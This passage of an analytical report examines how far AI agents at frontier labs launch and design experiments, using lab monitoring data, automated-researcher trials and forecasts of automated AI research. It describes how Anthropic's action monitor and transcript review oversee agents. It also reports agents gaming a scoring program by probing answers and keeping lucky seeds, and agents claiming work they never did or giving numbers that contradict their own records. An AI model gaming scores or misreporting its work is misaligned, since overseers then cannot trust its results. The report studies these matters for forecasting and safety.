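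Anthropic's monitoring data support the same conclusion. The company analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If they all came from these agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That is slow for an agent busy editing code, so many of the 30,000 were probably waiting for something. This estimate is rough, because the billion decisions may be a sample or include other platforms.

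An automated monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion in the month. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

An agent at Anthropic can therefore submit a job with only another program checking it, unless a separate rule requires human approval for that kind of job. Fifty transcripts a week is far too few for people to be approving ordinary experiments this way. Anthropic could probably count its agents' launches quite easily, since each submission has to pass through the monitor. It could then calculate the agents' share of all launches by also counting the jobs that people submit, which a scheduler normally logs.

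### A limit on the agents' share of compute

Anthropic came closer to reporting the share by compute when it published figures on how much of its computing power goes to safety. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work. For what it calls "AI-driven AI R&D", the figure was about 12%. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes this as 6 to 12% going to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research.

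Together, the two percentages limit how large the AI-driven part can be. Let x be its share of all research compute, and let h be the fraction of the remaining, human-driven compute that goes to safety. Assuming that AI-driven work is part of the total, the two parts have to average out to 6%:

0.12x + h(1 − x) = 0.06, so x = (0.06 − h)/(0.12 − h).

| Safety's share of human-driven compute (h) | AI-driven share of research compute (x) |
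|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 33% |
| 4% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% |

The AI-driven share is at most 50%, or about 57% if the true figures before rounding were 6.5% and 11.5%. It would be that high only if people's own research used no compute for safety. People at Anthropic certainly do some safety research themselves, so a share between 10% and 40% is more realistic. By this measure, agents had almost certainly not passed the crossover as of mid-July 2026.

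The meaning of "AI-driven" determines how close this is to the share by compute defined in the first section. If it means experiments that agents ran, the two are nearly the same. If it means experiments that agents both chose and ran, their share by compute could be well above 50%, because they may also have submitted many jobs at people's request. If it means only the processors that run the agents themselves, the limit doesn't apply to the experiments they launch.

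On the first of these meanings, Anthropic's data would fit the pattern expected from the OpenAI figures, with agents submitting most of the jobs but using less than half of the compute. The higher safety percentage for AI-driven work also fits. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model, and a lab would hand smaller experiments to agents first.

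### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff on how much AI helps them, and METR has evaluated one such survey. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model it had made, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey on how staff used the model.

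METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which would shift the result by five percentage points in a hypothetical survey of 20 people.

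METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely. For the same reason, readers could take too much comfort from the index's zero at AL5. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

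By autumn, staff reported far larger effects. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Most of METR's objections to the February survey apply at least as strongly to an informal poll. The keenest users may also be more likely to respond, and respondents may not consider whether they would have done all the same tasks without agents.

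Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, compared the 12 with a figure that doesn't rely on self-report. METR had found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from this to how much faster the researchers must be working:

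- Capabilities grow through better methods and through more training compute. If progress doubled and compute didn't speed up, methods must have improved about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She allows for uncertainty and uses 2 to 3.
- Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labor grows, labor has to rise with the square of the speed-up, so by 4 to 9 times.
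- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which means that keeping up the pace takes still more labor, perhaps 10 times as much.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to 12, but her result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experiment compute matter equally. In her simple model, methods improve at a rate proportional to labor raised to some power, which is 0.5 if the two matter equally. If the power were 0.7, the second step would give 2.7 to 4.8 times instead of 4 to 9, and if it were 0.3, it would give 10 to 39. The agreement between the two numbers is therefore weak support for the poll, and Cotra describes her estimate as very uncertain.

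Her calculation is perhaps more informative about experiments than about productivity. If effective labor grew tenfold without a matching increase in processors, researchers would have to run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully or let agents spend longer analyzing each result. Of these, only running smaller experiments would increase the number of launches.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute, or any other bottleneck, would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. It isn't confident in that assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Its summary of the data it saw, which thezvi reproduces, includes spending on running agents, lines of code by team and internal documents on autonomous research contributions, but no breakdown of experiments by who submitted them.

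Anthropic's rules for managing risk depend on the pace of progress, not on the share of research work that Claude leads. One threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy applies when AI plausibly makes capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing for its planned stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

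Anthropic could cross such thresholds while people still choose nearly all of its experiments. According to findings that thezvi quotes, METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

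## Trials in which agents chose, designed and ran experiments

The internal data from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that agents are taking over launching experiments much faster than choosing them. To design a larger share of experiments, agents would have to pick questions and plan experiments well enough that researchers let them do it. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents can do this.

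### Picking the next step in a research session

Anthropic tested one small part of research judgment, choosing what to do next. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Nobody carried out the proposed steps. Instead, a separate Claude model that could see how the session turned out judged whether the proposal or the researcher's actual choice was better.

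Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

The selection strongly favors the model, because Anthropic chose moments when it already knew that the researcher's choice could be improved. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had been a detour, while the model's step was never carried out and so could not fail. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both rates held for all of a researcher's choices, about 68% of those choices would have to be detours for the model to win half of them.

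A rather poor model could produce both results. Suppose every step is either good or bad, and the judge chooses at random between two steps of the same kind. A model that picks a good step a third of the time would then win 67% of the detour moments and 17% of the strong ones, close to the reported 64% and 20%. This calculation is simplified, since real steps aren't just good or bad and the detours probably happened at harder moments than average. It is only a reason not to take the 64% as evidence that the model has better judgment than a researcher.

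The change over time is more informative, since every model was tested on the same moments. But a difference of 13 percentage points is only about 17 of the 129 moments, and each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The models probably improved between November and April, but the test can't measure precisely by how much.

### A performance gap recovered in 800 hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a trial that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents choose and run experiments in parallel. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents trained a model to judge which of two chat replies was better.

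The score was the performance gap recovered:

(trained model − weak teacher) / (same model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75 (the percentages are invented).

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 cumulative hours that cost about $18,000. The human baseline isn't very demanding, because the two people tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The people would also have worked only 112 hours in total, assuming eight-hour days.

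People chose the problem, both models, the datasets, the scoring metric and the code for the baseline methods in advance. They also gave each agent a different but vague research direction. Within these limits, the agents designed every experiment. Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded onto a few ideas, such as having the model train on its own labels, and they improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

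The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to the scoring program as often as they liked, so an agent could learn the correct label for a test question by changing its answer and seeing whether the score rose. Agents also trained with many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. The score of 0.97 may therefore overstate how good the method is, and results on new data are better evidence.

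The agents' methods had mixed results. On two datasets that the agents had not optimized for, the best method scored 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code, according to Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Most of the human-tuned methods scored around 0.2. A second method worked for mathematics but failed for code. Wen and colleagues also tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained half a point, within the noise. They suspect that they applied it poorly and that a richer way of drawing out the model's own judgments might have worked, but this was the only test at a scale relevant to a frontier lab.

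The trial also leaves open whether agents need research taste when experiments are quick to run. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether their problem called for taste or only for a diverse set of attempts. Each training run took less than two hours and produced a numerical result, so a bad idea wasted little time. In an earlier version, they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiment ran, and the results were much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The agents apparently succeeded much more by reacting well to results than by predicting which experiments would work.

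### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used more problems and a larger human comparison. Agents worked on ten kinds of bad model behavior, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each behavior for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200 processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

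The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose ideas. They contributed 30, covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas faithfully and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

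Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents saw a score after every attempt, while the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed and could not improve it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it includes some luck.

The number of attempts would matter even without luck. The researchers supplied about four ideas per failure. If their ideas and the agents' were equally good on average and had the same bell-shaped spread, the best of four would be about one standard deviation above average and the best of 150 about 2.6. Agents with no better taste than the researchers would therefore be expected to win by a wide margin. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a lab might not care why the agents won. The reason matters a great deal for a forecast, because the advantage of making more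 attempts shrinks once each attempt is expensive.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents benefit from human direction. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, whereas assigned directions clearly helped in the weak-to-strong trial. The agents in this later trial used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, which may have given them enough variety. Even so, their methods were quite uniform. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

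In a further experiment, closer to a lab's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent optimized for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't mean that the agent nearly matched Anthropic's alignment training as a whole. But it does suggest that the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 is not the general rule.

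### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In all of these training trials, a program gave the agents feedback on their performance. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that feedback in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The questions were how to describe and control a language model's personas, and how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data.

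An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credits and full internet access. It had to write a paper, which an author of the original paper then graded as a conference reviewer would. The human baseline was therefore the original study, which had taken its authors months.

The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

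The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed GPU machines and compiled finished papers. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

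Both reviewers thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. The problems began when the agents had to decide what counted as a fair test. They tried their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped each idea after a weak result. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

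An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent all the money in just over two days, mostly before it had settled on an approach worth testing at scale. It found a real dataset to work with but again contributed nothing new.

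Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to deliver a paper and couldn't report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they released what they could of the reviews and logs for others to check. A larger problem for this topic is that producing a NeurIPS paper is much harder than producing a useful experiment. Most experiments at a lab are modest follow-ups, and an agent that can't write a good paper might still choose many of those well.

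### Experimental taste, measured in GPU-hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a stronger test of scored research. It is designed to test whether models choose good experiments, regardless of how well they code. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed agent writes the code for it and runs it, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100.

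Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA did the same job with the same coding agent and budget, but without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts tried each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each became the baseline. This is much fairer to people than the comparison by Chen and colleagues, because the experts could learn from each result.

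Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how little compute a model needs to match an expert's score. If the expert reaches a score after 40 GPU-hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. In AI 2027, the fictional Agent-2 has only the taste of a 25th-percentile lab scientist in January 2027. On average across the seven tasks it attempted (it refused the eighth), Opus 5.5 already used compute more efficiently than the best expert on each task.

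The multiplier measures how quickly a model matches the expert, with no extra credit for surpassing the expert. For the leading models, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores instead, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the model's probability that better taste alone could set off runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They rightly call this substitution naive, since it assumes that taste on tasks with a fixed problem and quick feedback carries over to the rest of AI research, an assumption the rejected papers put in doubt.

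### Choosing the question too

Three other studies from October 2026 left more of the choice to the agents. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, without suggesting any questions. Each model, both as a single agent and as a team, proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted their results, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then ran every proposal, each with at most 45 minutes on one GPU.

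AI judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. An agent that proposes a worthwhile experiment nearly half of the time is useful, but a lab with too few processors also needs to know which proposals to run, and the agents were little help with that. Their top choice matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first.

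The proposals also tended to be similar. For one paper, every run by the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument. Kanke had no human comparison, and people reading the same paper might also propose similar things. Still, the similarity fits with the finding, cited in the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

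In the second study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an honesty check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

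This looks worse than the NeurIPS trial, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting. The standard may explain part of the difference, because Lee and colleagues failed a paper for a single mismatch between text and code. Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of 15 papers, although it was also the judge. Most of the topics came from physics, chemistry and quantum computing, so the study is weaker evidence about a frontier lab's own experiments than the others are. It does show that agents struggle to meet conditions that take more than raising a number, even when they know every condition in advance.

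The third study is more encouraging but much smaller. In Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a standard coding agent running on a laptop found its own question and carried the work through to a revised paper, without research input from people. All five runs finished, and AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the level of a conference workshop. A person still set the broad area in one or two sentences, and changing those sentences in development runs coincided with large shifts in the agent's questions.

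### What a score does for an agent

Agents do so well on scored problems partly because people have already done some of the design. Whoever builds a benchmark decides which data are fair to use, what counts as success and which shortcuts to forbid. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their tasks took about 30 hours to design and implement. In the NeurIPS trial, the agents had to make these kinds of decisions themselves, and these were the ones they got wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

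An agent is also easier to trust when a program can score its results, because a lab can let it try a hundred things and look only at the best result. Without a score, somebody has to read the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so an agent's output could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A careful lab would therefore probably hold off on letting agents design such experiments even after they had become fairly good at it.

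The share by design is hard to define for forecasts because the agents in the scored trials chose every hypothesis they tested, but people chose the goal. In the first section, a researcher who told an agent to "find good settings" got credit for the design because the question was hers. By the same rule, the instruction "find a method that raises this score" makes the agents' share by design zero in both alignment trials. If each hypothesis counts as a separate question, their share is close to 100%.

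On the looser reading, the agents' share could pass one half very quickly. At the invented lab from the first section, people submit 1,000 jobs a month, all testing their own ideas. Seven searches like those of Chen and colleagues, with 150 methods each, would add 1,050 experiments that agents chose, which is more than half of the new total. At half an hour of training each, these would use about 525 GPU-hours, compared with 400,000 for people's jobs. The lab could then announce that agents design most of its experiments, even though those experiments use only about 0.1% of its experiment compute.

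How far agents could go beyond this depends on how much of a lab's research has a score that people trust. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Much of that work has a natural measure, such as a training program's speed. In Anthropic's standard test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview sped the code up 52-fold, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. If most experiments at a lab are of this kind, agents could choose the majority of them even if they never learned to ask good research questions.

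Other work has a measure of success, but applying it takes a lot of compute or time. A change to pre-training may look good on a small model and do nothing for a large one, as happened when Wen and colleagues moved a method to Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days, so each trial needs a long run. An agent can't try 150 ideas if every attempt occupies thousands of processors for a week. It has to predict which few are worth running, and the rankings in Kanke's study give little reason to think that agents can do this yet. Labs seem to act accordingly. Kanke cites a METR assessment of agents inside four frontier labs that found no sign that any lab had left its research agenda or budget to agents.

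## Forecasts by other researchers, expert panels and lab staff

The best-known forecasts since AI 2027 mostly predict what AI systems will be able to do, such as replacing a lab's programmers or building their own successors, rather than what share of experiments agents will design or launch. Estimating that share from these forecasts also requires assuming, at a minimum, that researchers will hand work over once agents can do it and that the lab will give agents access to its cluster for that work. OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 showed that a lab can withdraw such access quickly.

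### When AI could replace a lab's programmers

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, now forecasts the date of a milestone it calls the automated coder. A lab reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2 April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

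Kokotajlo and Lifland both relied heavily on METR's time horizons. New models had kept up the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

By a rough calculation, these two changes explain nearly all of Kokotajlo's revision. At the end of 2025, late 2029 was about 47 months away, or 8.5 doublings of 5.5 months each. Requiring a horizon only a third as long removes 1.6 doublings. The remaining doublings, about seven at four months each, take 28 months and end in spring 2028. The project's model is more complicated, but the forecast clearly depended on one trend and on a guess about the level it has to reach.

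It is hard to guess which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. METR measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while OpenAI's success rates for March 2026 imply about 51 minutes on OpenAI's internal research tasks. The one-year requirement presumably allows for some gap of this kind, but nobody knows how large the allowance should be. By August the forecasters were calling this a huge weakness, and they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

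They therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, to which they give the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers. In the simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today, u − 1 doubles every d months, and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait in months is

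t = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u, five months for d and 20 for U. These give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from mid-August 2026. The table shows how the date changes with other values from the update.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April) | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
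| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (the full model's median case) | September 2028 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much AI helps today. The figure from Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo accepts that staff probably exaggerate but argues that this matters little for the growth rate unless the exaggeration has increased a lot. The exaggeration may well have increased that much. If 1.25 was accurate and the true figure had reached only 2 by August, as Kokotajlo estimates, the doubling time was 5.5 months. That is close to the 5 months he uses, so he already seems to discount the surveys heavily.

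Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for each method. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. A reader also objected that revenue could keep rising through adoption and financing deals even if capability stopped improving.

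Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. With his parameters, it gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered this to 60%. All three forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't intervene. The AI Futures Project had listed no newer timelines update by 24 November 2026.

The milestone is easier to reach than its name suggests. Suppose AI makes a lab's engineers 20 times as productive. Without AI, the lab would get a twentieth of its present work done, so it would rather keep the AI than the engineers if AI alone could do more than that. The engineers might still be doing work the lab badly wanted. Another reader objected that speeding up programmers, however much, doesn't show that AI can work without them. The example partly answers this objection, because at a high uplift AI needs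 to do only a small share of the work alone to reach the milestone.

If labs give agents access and researchers use it, agents should launch more than half of experiments well before this point, so the medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 are late estimates of when that will happen. They are not estimates of when agents will design more than half of experiments, since software engineers mostly don't choose the research questions.

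The AI Futures Project's next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, is closer to experiment design. A reader of the project's blog copied the figures from its interactive charts. With the uplift method, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. His median for the superhuman researcher was November 2028, 13 months after the coder. The reader asked why another page of the same site put the two milestones seven months apart.

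Skewed distributions may explain this. When each step has some chance of taking very long, the difference between two median dates is larger than the median time between the two events. Thirteen months could therefore overestimate the period in which agents launch nearly all experiments while people still choose which ones to run.

### When AI could build its successor

On 4 May 2026, Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. According to The Decoder, he put the chance by 2027 at about 30%. If that means the end of 2027, the implied chance of it happening in 2028, if it hasn't happened before, is about 43%.

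Clark bases the forecast on public benchmarks that all show the same trend. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. PostTrainBench is closer to building a successor, because its agents train small open models to do better on a set of tests. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that the labs' own researchers had made. Clark expects a model to train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but perhaps only a model well behind the frontier, since frontier models cost much more and take many people to build.

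He also infers from METR's time horizons that AI can now do tasks that take a few hours, including launching experiments. This seems somewhat optimistic, given that OpenAI's agents later succeeded unaided at only 35% of launching tasks.

Clark also draws on the labs' stated goals, citing OpenAI's research intern, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers and a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that had raised $500 million to automate AI research. He calls Google DeepMind the most circumspect of the three big labs and quotes its position that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible". That position gives no date and doesn't describe who runs DeepMind's experiments now.

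Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, is less than half as confident as Clark. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he put the probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 at about 26%, where full automation means that firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. He gave 30% for parity, a weaker milestone at which a lab would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's for a similar milestone was early 2030.

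Greenblatt had recently almost doubled his odds of full automation. In his own trials, agents had done what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two very large software projects. The work was easy and cheap to check, so an agent could write tests, see what failed and keep fixing it. Bad decisions rarely ruined a project. But he thinks that only a small part of today's AI research is like this, because checking a result usually takes an expensive run, or because setting up the experiment and interpreting it takes good judgment.

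Greenblatt also tried a hard but checkable research task, improving something that people had already optimized well. The agent made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was poor at finding ideas and at deciding which to pursue, and it spent a lot of time waiting for its many runs. On safety research projects, he often made up for agents' poor taste by having them work much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work. If a lab did the same, its agents' share of launches would rise because they would run more experiments to compensate for their poor choices.

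Greenblatt's 26% and Clark's 60% can be read as forecasts of who runs experiments only if labs would make full use of an AI that could build its successor unaided. A lab that didn't trust such an AI could still require people to approve every large run or set the research agenda. If the lab did use the AI fully, agents would design and launch nearly every experiment.

### Months-long projects within two years

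On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark, OpenAI's Pachocki and 18 other researchers published a joint paper on the automation of AI research. 정 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* that the researchers think AI could mostly automate complex research projects within two years, including projects that take people months. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, is more guarded in its online summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, writing that "some experts think" full automation could come within the next few years.

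Whether two years is plausible depends a lot on which time horizon one extrapolates. Three months of work is about 500 hours. METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which is five doublings short of 500. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 500 hours around the end of 2027. On OpenAI's own research tasks, however, the 50% horizon was only about 2.2 hours in October 2026, which is 7.8 doublings short. To reach 500 hours in two years, that horizon would have to double every three months, but it had been doubling about every five months.

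The summary also describes the present more favorably than the data support. It says OpenAI's systems are "routinely completing" tasks that would take staff days, but OpenAI's November figures suggest that agents working alone finished only about a sixth of three-day tasks. It also describes Anthropic's 26% as work done "with only high-level supervision", although at that level people also correct and approve the work.

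Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and the authors argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions. If a million agents worked alongside 5,000 people, and each agent submitted as many jobs as each person, agents would submit 99.5% of the jobs. As in AI 2027, though, the size of the cluster would limit how much computing each experiment could use. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the authors accept that hardware limits, hard-to-automate work and diminishing returns could prevent runaway progress.

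These forecasts are not fully independent of one another. Clark wrote one, signed another and co-wrote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Pachocki, who signed the September paper in a personal capacity, also announced OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by 2028. The AI Futures Project cited lab researchers' continued confidence as a minor reason for moving its dates earlier.

### Who would choose the experiments

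*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes three possible futures but gives no dates or probabilities. In the first, progress stalls because the trends level off or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since none of the capabilities it measures has slowed yet. In the second, which Anthropic thinks the evidence points to, AI does most of the development but people still set the directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace of development depends almost entirely on computing power.

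The future Anthropic thinks likely implies that agents launch nearly all experiments. The share they would design is less clear, because it depends on whether a person who gives a broad direction counts as setting the question. Anthropic doesn't rule out a later move to full automation, so its forecast is compatible with Clark's odds.

Participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop held a wider range of views. Most of those with strong opinions expected either rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that levels off while AI is still worse than people in some key areas. CSET's January 2026 report briefly describes four ways the automation of research could go. The table's columns on launches and design are inferences from those descriptions.

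| CSET's model | Agents' share of launches | Agents' share of design | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Near 100% | Near 100% | Keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | High | High | Levels off early |
| Amdahl's law | Near 100% | Low | Manageable |
| Expanding pie | High for established kinds of work | Low for new kinds | Possibly very fast |

In the "fizzle" scenario, automation spreads as it does in the "explosion", but each round of research yields too little to speed up the next. In the "Amdahl's law" scenario, AI takes over tasks such as coding and running experiments but can't come up with whole new research programs, which limits how fast research advances. In the "expanding pie" scenario, people keep finding that progress requires new contributions that AI can't yet make.

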